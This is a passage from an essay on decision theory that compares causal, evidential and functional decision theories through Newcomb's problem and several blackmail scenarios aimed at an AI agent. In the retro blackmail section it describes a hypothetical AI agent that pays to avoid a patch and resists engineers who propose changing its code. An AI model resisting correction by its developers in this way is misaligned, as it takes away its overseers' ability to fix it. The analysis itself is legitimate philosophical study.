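Not everyone accepts this description of Son-of-CDT. One objection is that the agent at 7am is choosing an algorithm rather than boxes, and the natural choice is a general algorithm that does well in Newcomb's problem. On this view, the agent has no obvious reason to add a clause that returns it to its old way of deciding if the prediction turns out to rest on an old scan.

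The agent would add the exception for old predictions to get the $1,000 in box A. By its calculation, the exception does not affect whether box B is full when the prediction is old, but lets the agent take box A as well. If m is the probability of meeting an old prediction, the exception is worth $1,000 × m, so the agent gains by adding it if doing so costs less than that.

The exception is often worth very little. If the agent has a 1% chance of facing a prediction based on an old scan, the exception is worth $10. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth a tenth of a cent, and the agent might not bother to write it. The agent could also mistake a new scan for an old one and take both boxes. Omega would have foreseen this, and the agent would lose $999,000. When old and new scans are equally likely, a CDT agent should leave the exception out if it would misdate more than about one new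 scan in a thousand.

The critics can therefore be right about a particular agent. But that agent would have left out the exception to save trouble, and it would put it back if the $1,000 in box A became $100,000 or old predictions became common. It also badly misjudges the exception's value. Each time the exception applies, an accurate Omega has left box B empty because of it, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 × m for an exception that loses it $999,000 × m.

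Part of the disagreement is about how much the agent can specify. Standard CDT doesn't cover self-modification, so somebody has to add it. If the agent can write any policy it likes, it will include the exception for old predictions whenever that is easy and reliable enough. But it may only be able to choose between keeping CDT and adopting a logical decision theory without exceptions. Let n be the probability of meeting a new prediction and m the probability of meeting an old one. Adopting the logical theory then gains $999,000 × n and, as the agent sees it, loses $1,000 × m, so the agent adopts it unless old predictions are more than 999 times as likely as new ones.

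Another objection reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. A CDT agent that wants to produce paperclips will choose whichever successor causes the most paperclips. A successor that follows a logical decision theory would collect the million even from an Omega with an old scan, and could spend it on paperclips. So the agent should hand control to that successor.

The word "causes" is wrong here. Creating the successor would put money in box B only if Omega then made a new scan and revised its prediction. Since the prediction rests on the old scan, the CDT agent calculates that both successors would find the same amount in box B, and that the one taking both boxes would have $1,000 more to spend on paperclips. Agents that hand over control to a one-boxer do end up with more paperclips, but this is a correlation, which CDT does not count.

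People who believe in CDT could come close to a logical decision theory without noticing the exception. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay imagines two such people, Alice and Bob, who agree that two-boxing is correct when the problem takes them by surprise, but that they should commit in advance to taking one box. Since they might meet any number of similar problems, they work out a general rule, which ends up looking much like a logical decision theory. A third commenter, dxu, replies that Alice and Bob would still take both boxes if Omega made its prediction before their conversation, even if Omega could predict how the conversation would end.

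A more serious limit is that "logical after seven, causal before" describes a CDT agent's successor only if predictors respond solely to what it will do, but some might respond to how it thinks. Arbital describes a being who fills box B only for agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order, and leaves it empty for agents that take one box for any other reason. A CDT agent that expected to meet this being after 7am would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. What a CDT agent becomes therefore depends partly on whom it expects to meet.

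### Paying for a guard and paying to send him away

An agent that can't edit its own code may still be able to buy a commitment. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent that expects a visit from Omega pays an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it if it takes box A. The agent would pay much more if it had to, since even a $100,000 fee would leave it with $900,000. After Omega has made its prediction and left, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away. It pays, because box A is worth $1,000.

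If Omega foresaw all of this, box B is empty. The agent has spent $200 to collect $1,000 and is left with $800. It would have had $1,000 without the guard, and $999,900 if it had kept him.

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The agent's earlier and later selves want different things from the same future choice, and each will pay to get its way. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes the standard example, in which someone prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Many people have both preferences. The second pair of gambles amounts to a 34% chance of playing the first pair, so one can set up a game with a switch that selects between the certain $2,400 and the gamble on $2,500. The player pays a penny to set the switch one way before learning whether the game will go ahead, and another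 penny to set it back after learning that it will.

Yudkowsky himself sets out how a causal theorist can deny that the CDT agent is like this gambler. The gambler has changed his mind about the same thing, whereas the CDT agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to $0. Committing to one box before the scan gives up box A and makes Omega fill box B. After the scan, the same commitment only gives up box A. The agent chooses between different sets of effects at the two times, so on this view any reversal of preference is "illusory".

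Yudkowsky answers with a test based only on outcomes. If agents who take an action get the same result no matter when they decided on it, then paying to decide earlier is a sign of inconsistency. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because Omega predicts last-minute one-boxers as well as those who committed in advance, and both get $1,000,000. The causal theorist will say that only those who committed in advance *caused* the money to be there.

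He then shows that one could make the same kind of excuse for EDT. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda, a trial assigns each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the soda that creates the desire for chocolate gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In 90% of cases, the subject's choice of ice cream matches the soda.

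| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT's value, committing before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| EDT's value, choosing after the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |

An EDT agent would commit itself to vanilla before drinking the soda and want chocolate afterwards. It could say that it has not really changed its mind, because choosing chocolate is good news only after the soda. Few causal theorists would accept this defence. Yudkowsky argues that they shouldn't accept a similar defence of CDT, that a choice has different effects at different times.

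This challenge is fair but not decisive. A causal theorist thinks that effects are reasons for acting and that news is not, so for her the two excuses are not equally good. The test by outcomes will persuade only people who already doubt that it matters how an outcome came about. The guard's fees are harder to dismiss, because the agent has spent $200 and would have been better off with either half of its plan than with both.

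### One problem in two stages

Causal theorists can accept both of the agent's decisions by dividing Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers the information it will use. In the first stage, a player can still influence what goes into box B and should commit to taking one box. In the second stage, two-boxing is worth more than one-boxing given the evidence she has at any point in her deliberation. The high figure for one-boxing relies on evidence she would have only after taking one box.

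In this analysis, as for the CDT agent at 7am, the cutoff is the scan, not the filling of the boxes. Timing is also essential in Neal's version, where the player has plenty of time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes. Earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and the two theories might then agree.

For a human, the first stage is the awkward one. She has to commit now to a choice she expects to regard as a mistake later, and then keep to it when nothing stops her from taking another $1,000.

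Wanting to become a one-boxer in the first stage does not prove that one-boxing is rational. Carlsmith points out that if Omega paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring that belief even though it would be false. The comparison is not exact, because the believer has to get a fact wrong, while a one-boxer can know that Omega has gone and that her choice does not physically move any money. The question at issue is whether she is still making a mistake.

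One could also evaluate choices from the standpoint of the first stage after it has ended. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, possibly a hypothetical one, before it found itself in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the answer is to take one box. A CDT agent scanned at 6am could do that calculation at 7am and get the right figures, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. It would not act on them, because it evaluates its choice from 7am, when the scan is already over.

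Rewriting itself does cure the agent of dynamic inconsistency from then on. Son-of-CDT always takes one box if Omega scanned it after 7am and both boxes if the scan was earlier. Its choice doesn't change during the day, so it has no reason to hire a guard to enforce that choice or to pay for release later. An observer who checked only for reversals after 7am would find nothing wrong with it. But it would still get only $1,000 from every Omega with a scan from before 7am, and anyone who had kept its original source code could exploit it in the same way.

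## Blackmail after the threat has arrived

In Newcomb's problem, the player chooses without seeing whether Omega put money in box B, because the box is closed. A blackmailer who acts on predictions can't hide the result this way, because victims pay only if they know about the threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a case, which they call counterfactual blackmail.

An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty, and for predicting what AI systems will do, obtains its source code and can predict it perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. If she deploys it, the virus will lie dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $100 million within that time. She would send the agent proof of this along with her demand. She is very averse to risk, so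 she will deploy the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

A victim of ordinary blackmail can hope that the blackmailer is bluffing, especially if carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer too. The virus rules out a bluff, because it runs without any further decision by the researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller case with the same feature, called mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer starts a program that will publish something incriminating, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running.

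### The calculation at three moments

Suppose the agent learns of the plan before the researcher takes its code. If it remains a CDT agent, she will find that it would pay, deploy the virus and collect $100 million. If it rewrites itself to refuse, she will find that out too and won't deploy the virus. Because the rewrite comes before the theft, the agent counts the $100 million saved as an effect of the rewrite, and would pay for the chance to rewrite itself. As in the trade, the new rule must also remain in place through later edits, or the researcher will foresee its deletion and deploy the virus anyway.

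Suppose the agent did not act before the virus was in place. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. If someone offers to turn it into an agent that refuses, it calculates that accepting would cost it at least $50 million more, so it would pay up to $50 million to keep its code as it is.

| What the agent is choosing | Cost if it pays or will pay | Cost if it refuses or will refuse | CDT's choice |
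|---|---|---|---|
| What to become, before the theft | $100 million | $0 | Become a refuser |
| Whether to pay, after the virus is in place | $100 million | $150 million | Pay |
| Whether to become a refuser, after the virus is in place | $100 million | $150 million | Stay a payer |

An agent that could write any policy would turn itself into Son-of-CDT at the third moment. It would then pay this researcher but refuse anyone who takes its code from that point on. This doesn't settle what happens when a blackmailer works from the agent's original code.

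The rewrite can be worthwhile even if the researcher is an imperfect predictor. Suppose she recognises every payer but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Before the theft, becoming a refuser has an expected cost of $150 million × e, compared with $100 million for remaining a payer, so the rewrite is worthwhile if e is less than two thirds. In general, e must be less than the demand divided by the threatened loss. For mechanical blackmail, that limit is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000. An agent following their functional decision theory uses these averages even after the blackmail letter arrives, whereas a CDT agent uses them only beforehand.

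### What seeing the virus changes

In the trade against a copy, neither copy has seen what the other will do. If their shared reasoning leads to giving, both get $200, and nothing either of them knows rules this out. The blackmailed agent, however, knows that the virus is already in place, so it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It wanted to be a refuser so that the researcher would not use the virus, but it can see that she already has. Refusing also makes both the agent and the researcher poorer, whereas a copy that gives away its token at least makes the other copy richer.

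An EDT agent also pays the blackmailer once it has seen the virus, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. It gives its token to its copy and takes one box from Omega, because those choices are evidence of a better outcome. But once it is certain that the virus is in place, refusing to pay is evidence only that it will lose $150 million. For the same reason, an EDT agent takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent and it can see the million.

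Critics who want the agent to refuse therefore need more than the correlation that supported giving and one-boxing. They must also hold that an agent should sometimes choose as if it had not yet made its observations. Soares and Fallenstein accept this and would have the agent choose a whole policy before taking its observations into account.

A CDT agent could have a causal reason to refuse if the researcher predicts its choice by running a detailed simulation, and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, refusing causes her to leave the virus alone, which saves the original $100 million. If it is the original, refusing costs $50 million. A CDT agent that cared about the original's money, and expected the original to pay, would refuse if it thought the chance of being the simulation was above one third.

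But a researcher might reason about the code without running it, and then the agent would have no such doubt. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* similarly leaves simulations out, because functional decision theory is supposed to change what an agent does even when the predictor is right only 60% of the time, and a predictor that poor need not be simulating anyone in detail.

### Schwarz's case for paying

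The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, defends paying in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks readers to imagine that they have committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and that they can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks they should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He argues that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table", so it can't be a reason for choosing any of the available options.

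He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a committed refuser could end up in this situation. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to later blackmailers.

Derek Parfit had drawn the same distinction between having a disposition and acting on it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. Parfit grants that it might be better for people to become disposed to ignore threats, but he denies that this would make it rational to ignore a threat when doing so is disastrous.

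The $1 demand makes the case for paying look stronger than it is. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers. It would recommend paying any blackmailer a reader is likely to imagine. A commenter on Schwarz's post made this objection, and Schwarz replied that the theory would still recommend refusing at some low enough error rate. He is right, but few people have reliable intuitions about a predictor that good. When the demand is $100 million and the threatened loss is $150 million, the theories disagree at far more ordinary error rates, and paying is less obviously right.

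But his argument about the available options doesn't depend on the amounts. One reply is that the person reading the demand might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whom the blackmailer is considering while deciding whether to act. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says everybody accepts that an agent should commit itself to refusing blackmail if it can do so in time. The dispute is about an agent that never had the chance, such as an AI that receives a threat the moment it comes into existence. The essay argues that refusing then makes sense only if one believes something unusual about reality. Perhaps there are other branches of reality in which refusing prevents the threat. Perhaps refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that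 something else happened instead. Or perhaps the agent is an abstract computation and might not be in the physical world at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory needs no particular metaphysics, and that CDT agents also imagine impossible things. The essay replies that only functional decision theory has an agent imagine that its own choice could make its current situation impossible.

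That difference makes blackmail a weaker objection than the trade is to what CDT recommends in the moment. One can consistently think that two copies should give each other their tokens and that an agent facing a live virus should pay. EDT recommends both. But blackmail shows just as well that CDT lacks reflective consistency, since the agent would have paid up to $100 million beforehand to become one that refuses.

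Schwarz can accept that too, because he thinks an agent can refuse without deciding to. He explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without making a decision. An agent that had rewritten itself before the theft would refuse in this way if the researcher misjudged it and deployed the virus.

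A companion proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that people make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They could then refuse out of loyalty to their past selves, without having to call refusal the rational choice. Neither idea gives a CDT agent a reason to refuse if it has made no commitment by the time the virus is in place.

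### Pride in place of a new decision theory

A designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering asking him for hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both suffer. He would rather pay, and Stormy knows it, so she blackmails him. But if Donald is so proud that he would rather both suffer than submit, CDT tells him to refuse. Stormy knows this, so she leaves him alone.

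Schwarz makes a similar suggestion for the Prisoner's Dilemma against a clone. Concern for the other player solves both that problem and the token trade. For a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. In a comment on his later post, he adds that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing those who make unfair offers.

Pride can make the agent refuse to pay the researcher $100 million to avoid a $150 million loss, but only if submitting feels as bad as losing more than $50 million on top of the payment. Suppose it feels as bad as losing $60 million. The agent will refuse to pay $100 million but will pay $80 million, because the payment and the hurt pride together come to less than $150 million. A researcher who knows this can ask for just under $90 million. Pride therefore reduces how much the researcher can demand, but it prevents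 blackmail altogether only if submitting feels at least as bad as the whole threatened loss.

Caring about others makes a CDT agent more vulnerable to blackmail. If it cared about the researcher as much as itself, it would pay even more readily, because paying only moves $100 million from the agent to the researcher, while refusing costs the two of them $300 million in total. The designer therefore has to make the agent generous towards its copies, spiteful towards blackmailers, and able to tell them apart.

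*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) shows how hard it is to define blackmail. Someone who won't settle for less than $80 in a negotiation seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who asks for $50 may be reasonable. A barista also refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that hates giving in to threats but defines them badly might turn down ordinary bargains.

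Neither pride nor concern for others gives an agent a reason to leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes, but replies that such situations practically never arise. A designer could make the agent dislike taking box A, but would then be working out the desired choice separately and writing it into the agent's values. One of Schwarz's commenters objects that adding to the utility function in this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. It is also a practical problem for an owner who wanted an agent that makes money, because the agent would now sometimes rather lose it.

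An agent already under threat wouldn't change its values anyway, because it would judge the change by the values it has now. A proud successor would lose an extra $50 million by standing firm, and the agent's current values give no weight to the satisfaction the successor would get from doing so.

Before the theft, the same agent would choose to become proud if it had no better way of deterring the researcher. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a change of this kind, in which an AI publicly alters its utility function so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it. The change deters blackmailers only if they learn of it before they act, so new values have the same deadline as a new decision procedure. A CDT agent that is already looking at the virus gains nothing by adopting them.

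### Threats that may come again

A CDT agent can also refuse without changing its values or code, if it expects more threats and expects other blackmailers to hear what it did. Refusing the researcher costs an extra $50 million now. If refusing deters everyone who would have made the same demand later, it saves $100 million for each of those demands. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the agent would otherwise expect more than 0.5 further demands on average. For example, if each payment is followed by another demand with a fixed probability, the agent should refuse the first demand when that probability is above one third.

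This is the ordinary reason for shops and governments to refuse blackmailers, and it needs no logical connection, because refusing causes other people to expect more refusals. It probably also partly explains the feeling that giving in to the researcher must be a mistake, since real threats are seldom guaranteed to be the last. Schwarz therefore stipulates that his $1 demand will never recur. Anyone who still wants to refuse under that condition really disagrees with CDT.

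Reputation is less dependable against blackmailers who can predict the agent. Suppose everyone knows that exactly ten of them will threaten it in turn. The agent will pay the tenth because it has no later blackmailer to deter. The tenth can work this out from the agent's code, whatever the agent did before. Refusing the ninth would therefore achieve nothing, so the agent pays the ninth as well, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. If each demands $100 million, the agent loses $1 billion. It might still have reason to refuse if it didn't know which threat would be the last. Otherwise, to avoid paying, it would have to rewrite itself before the first blackmailer read its code.

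## Blackmail aimed at the agent's original source code

In the earlier problems, a CDT agent could protect itself by rewriting itself before somebody copied it, scanned it or stole its code. Soares and Fallenstein devised the retro blackmail problem to show that sometimes no rewrite is early enough. The researcher with the virus now has the agent's original source code, which its programmers finished before the agent ever ran. Her prediction therefore depends on something that was fixed before the agent could do anything about it.

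Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the original code.
2. The agent, which knows what she is planning, has a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher predicts from the original code whether the agent will pay, allowing for any rewrite it will have made by then. She deploys the virus only if she is confident that it will pay.
4. If the virus is in place, the agent either pays her $100 million or loses $150 million.

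The relevant rewrite, or patch, would make the agent refuse to pay the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would reject this patch even if the first two steps were swapped, so that nobody had obtained the code yet. No change the agent makes to itself would alter an old copy in somebody's archive.

### The calculation at the second step

The researcher is not looking at the agent as it is now. She is working out what an instance of it, started from the original code, would do. That instance will also get a chance to adopt the patch. By causal reasoning its choice is independent of the agent's own, so the agent considers both possibilities:

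- If the instance adopts the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and leaves the virus alone. The agent loses nothing, whether or not it has adopted the patch itself.
- If the instance does not adopt the patch, she deploys the virus. The agent then loses $100 million if it can still pay, and $150 million if the patch stops it from paying.

Let b be the agent's probability that the virus is coming regardless of what it does now. The expected cost is $150 million × b with the patch and $100 million × b without it, so the patch looks worse by $50 million × b. That difference is $5 million if the agent thinks blackmail has a 10% chance, and $50 million if it is sure of blackmail. No value of b makes the patch look better, so the agent doesn't adopt it.

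Soares and Fallenstein contrast this with the reasoning they would like a decision theory to capture, which is that the instance will consider the same patch for the same reasons and so reach the same conclusion. If the agent adopts the patch, the instance does too, and the researcher can tell from the original code that she would get nothing. An agent that reasons this way never faces the virus and keeps all its money, while a CDT agent loses $100 million.

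This is harder for a causal theorist to defend than paying an ordinary blackmailer, where the best argument for paying was that the victim could see the threat had already arrived. At the second step here, the agent has seen no virus, because the researcher hasn't decided whether to use it, so the agent can adopt the patch without ignoring anything it has observed. Even an EDT agent, which pays once it sees the virus, would adopt the patch before then, because adopting it is excellent evidence that no virus is coming.

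A causal theorist could also accept the usual advice to bind oneself against blackmail in advance, but that advice depends on binding having good effects. In retro blackmail, binding has no good effects that CDT can count, however early the agent does it. Only the programmers could have causally prevented the blackmail, by writing different code.

A CDT agent might still adopt the patch if the researcher is a perfect predictor and the agent is somehow already certain that it will adopt it. The agent then expects the researcher to foresee this, so b is zero and the patch costs nothing. CDT is indifferent, and the agent may as well go ahead. But if the researcher mistakes even one refuser in a million for a payer, the patch looks $50 worse, and a strict CDT agent backs out. Once it realises that it will back out, it has to expect the virus.

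### Paying to avoid the patch

In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein remark that a CDT agent expecting retro blackmail might pay $49 million to prevent the patch. The amount depends on how likely the agent thinks the researcher's instance is to avoid the patch too. The agent can consistently be certain that it will, in which case b is 1 and the patch looks $50 million worse. Paying $49 million to stay unpatched then seems to leave the agent $1 million better off.

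The agent then also pays the researcher, so it loses $149 million in total. An agent that would have accepted the patch, and whose original code showed this, loses nothing.

Paying is not always foolish, however. Suppose an engineer is about to install the patch without asking, and nothing in the original code hints at this. The researcher will still predict that the agent will pay, so she will deploy the virus, and the patched agent will lose $150 million. The CDT agent's figures are correct here, as they were for the programmer who edited only one of two copies. CDT makes the same calculation if the engineer asks for the agent's consent, but in that case the researcher can predict the reasoning behind the agent's answer, and she never blackmails an agent that would say yes.

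The agent might therefore resist engineers who proposed the patch. It can show them a calculation in which the patch loses up to $50 million. They could not persuade it by pointing out that agents with the patch do better, because it would reply that those agents were never going to face the virus.

### Why the successor is still vulnerable

If the agent can write any policy it likes, rather than only accept or reject the patch, it will turn itself into Son-of-CDT. But Son-of-CDT still pays blackmailers who predict its behavior from code older than the rewrite, so the retro blackmailer gets her $100 million. A thief with backups from before and after the rewrite would do better to base the prediction on the earlier one.

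Later rewrites do not remove the weakness, because Son-of-CDT keeps its cutoff and passes it on to any agents it builds. Choosing a whole policy without considering its observations does not help the agent either, since Soares and Fallenstein find that updateless CDT still pays the blackmailer in this case.

The agent has more reason to write the exception for old code here than in Newcomb's problem. If the chance of retro blackmail is one in a million, being free to pay is worth $50 to the agent, whereas being free to take box A was worth a tenth of a cent.

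As before, the exception works only if the agent can tell which version of its code a blackmailer has. If it can't, refusing everyone saves $100 million for each would-be blackmailer with the new code and, by the agent's calculation, costs $50 million for each one with the old code. A CDT agent would therefore refuse everyone if more than a third of them had the new code. A researcher with the old code would foresee this and not deploy the virus, so it is in her interest to let the agent know which version she has.

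### The reply that the agent may be the simulation

A CDT agent may be able to escape this blackmail in the same way as ordinary blackmail, where a victim who might be the blackmailer's simulation had a causal reason to refuse. If the researcher makes her prediction by running the original code up to the second step, an agent deciding whether to adopt the patch can't be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation.

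Several people independently came up with this reply, first for Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented it in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), as a solution he had not seen discussed before. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) contains the same idea and notes that he had written a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. His 2026 paper works out the calculations in detail.

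Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B if the agent is simulated, and only gives up $1,000 if the agent is real. If blackmail would be certain without the patch, the patch has the same gain and loss as refusing ordinary blackmail.

| Choice | Effect if simulated | Effect if real | CDT favours it if |
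|---|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | Real agent gains $1,000,000 | Agent loses $1,000 | s is above 1/1001 |
| Adopting the patch | Real agent saves $100 million | Agent loses $50 million | s is above 1/3 |

Each threshold is the value of s at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. For Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 × s equals $1,000 × (1 − s) when s is 1/1001. For retro blackmail, $100 million × s equals $50 million × (1 − s) when s is 1/3.

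If there is one simulation and one real agent, it seems natural to set s at one half. Both Neal and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calculate that one-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. The patch is worth $25 million. Neal notes that with a nearly perfect predictor, EDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at almost $999,000, twice the CDT figure. He explains that each instance of a CDT agent counts only the effect of its own choice. When both instances take one box, the two effects add up to the full $999,000.

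The agent may have no particular reason to expect blackmail, but this does not change the threshold for the patch. If blackmail is unlikely, the agent is unlikely to be in a blackmailer's simulation, but a patch is also unlikely to leave it worse off if it is real, so the expected benefit and expected harm of patching shrink together. The relevant credence is therefore how likely the agent is to be the simulation, given that there is a researcher who would otherwise blackmail it.

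The reply is less secure for blackmail because the threshold is higher. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor who flips a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should think it is to be the simulation. The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin flip and can't tell which waking it is. On one view, heads and tails are still equally likely, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. On the other, the agent should weight each position, simulated or real, by the expected number of instances in it, which gives 1/3.

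Either figure is far more than a CDT agent needs to take one box. But suppose the researcher runs the code only if her coin lands tails, and otherwise deploys the virus because she knows that CDT agents generally pay. An agent that expects its other instance to stay unpatched will reject the patch if its credence is 1/4 and be indifferent if its credence is 1/3. Yet adopting the patch would reduce the agent's average loss from $100 million to $75 million.

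### Whether the simulation cares about the real agent

The reply also assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. A simulation gets no money itself, and the researcher will probably shut it down as soon as she has her answer. So if an agent cares only about itself, its choice matters to it only in the case where it is real. It should decide as if it were certainly real, which under CDT means taking both boxes and rejecting the patch.

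Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two have almost identical thoughts and neither can be sure which one it is. He also doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about exactly who they are now would have no reason to care about their own future. Aaronson, replying to a comment on his post, simply assumed that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an essay that defends one-boxing on these grounds, admits that the assumption may be where the theory fails.

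For software, the answer depends on how the designers specified its goal. An agent that wants a particular company's bank balance to be as high as possible will want this even in a simulation. But if the agent wants the largest possible number in whatever account it is connected to, it has no reason to help when simulated, because that account is imaginary. The mirror trade had a similar complication, since money for "me" meant something different after the copying.

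The researcher could also make sure the agent knows it is real by changing the code she runs so that the instance wants paperclips instead of dollars. The instance would stand to lose 100 million paperclips by paying or 150 million by refusing. The calculation has the same form, so it still gives her the prediction she needs. But if the real agent knows that she makes her prediction this way, it can tell from wanting dollars that it is not the instance, so s is zero and the way out no longer works.

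### Predicting the agent without running it

A bigger problem is that the researcher may not need to run anything. They could read the code, recognise that the agent uses CDT, and predict from the short calculation with b that it will reject the patch.

Aaronson replies to this kind of objection that predicting a person's choice in Newcomb's problem is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it could also predict everything else about that person. A player could base the choice on anything. In Aaronson's example, the player counts the letters in some words connected with an annoying summer camp counsellor, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. A predictor who can foresee that must have a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the player. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) repeats the argument and calls it the only justification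 for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Some commenters on Aaronson's post were not convinced. One thought that a predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Another doubted that people can base a decision on any part of their experience. A third objection was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player had heard of it and accepted it.

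That last objection applies particularly well to a CDT agent. It ignores letter counts and summer camps and takes whichever option it calculates will have the best effects, so its choice is about as far from you-complete as a choice can be. The argument is stronger for people, whose thinking is messy enough that Neal thinks only a detailed simulation of it could predict them almost perfectly.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers extending the reply to predictors who don't literally simulate anyone. If something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself, and so wonder whether it is itself an entity in the predictor's mind. This would cover a researcher who predicts the agent by reasoning about its code. But the agent would also have to take seriously the possibility that it is only a few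 lines of arithmetic in a notebook, and an agent that is reading live share prices and running a business has fairly good evidence against that.

In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, Soares calls the thought that one might be in a simulation an "intuition pump", a way of making one-boxing feel right. He mentions precommitment as another and says a person can use either. The difference is important for a CDT agent, because only the possibility of being in a simulation gives it a causal reason to take one box.

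### Running the code three times

Even if the researcher does run the code, she can take away the agent's reason to adopt the patch by running the code three times and going by the majority. A deterministic program will do the same thing each time, so she learns nothing from the extra runs, but they change the agent's calculation. If the agent expects the other two runs to reject the patch, adopting it in one run won't change the majority. Adopting it therefore saves nothing if the agent is simulated, and still costs $50 million if the agent is real, so the agent rejects the patch however confident it is that it is a simulation.

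Neal examines Newcomb's problem with three simulations and assumes that the players can randomise. If every other instance is certain to take one box, a single instance that takes both cannot change the majority. It gains $1,000 if it is real, which has a one in four chance, so taking both boxes looks $250 better. Neal finds that the best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which raises the expected payoff by eight cents over always taking one. This policy is stable because an instance that expects the others to follow it gains nothing by doing otherwise. But there is another stable solution, in which every instance always takes both boxes and the real player gets $1,000.

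This is a general limitation of the approach. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that, under certain conditions, the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand is among those CDT accepts. CDT accepts a policy if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it, and several policies can pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, CDT accepts never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst.

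The patch has the same ambiguity even when the researcher runs the code only once. The threshold of one third applies if the agent expects its other instance not to adopt the patch. If it expects the other instance to adopt it, any value of s above zero is enough. Adopting the patch then costs nothing if the agent is real, because the researcher won't deploy the virus, and saves $150 million if the agent is simulated. So when s is above zero but below one third, a CDT agent will adopt the patch if and only if it expects to.

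The paper's proofs also require the other party's behaviour to change smoothly, or at least without sudden jumps, as the agent's policy changes. The researcher might instead calculate the probability that the agent will pay and deploy the virus only if it is above 99%, so a rise from 98.9% to 99.1% would make her deploy it. The paper includes cases with such jumps in which no reasonable way of assigning these credences always makes CDT accept the best policy.

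A CDT agent may protect itself from the blackmail if it knows the researcher will run its code once and it wants the real agent to prosper, but the researcher has good reason to set up the blackmail differently.

The blackmailer would be making a mistake if she ran a poor simulation. If the simulated agent noticed that it was in a simulation, it would adopt the patch to save the real agent $100 million. She would then conclude that the agent would refuse to pay, although the real agent, knowing itself to be real, would have paid.

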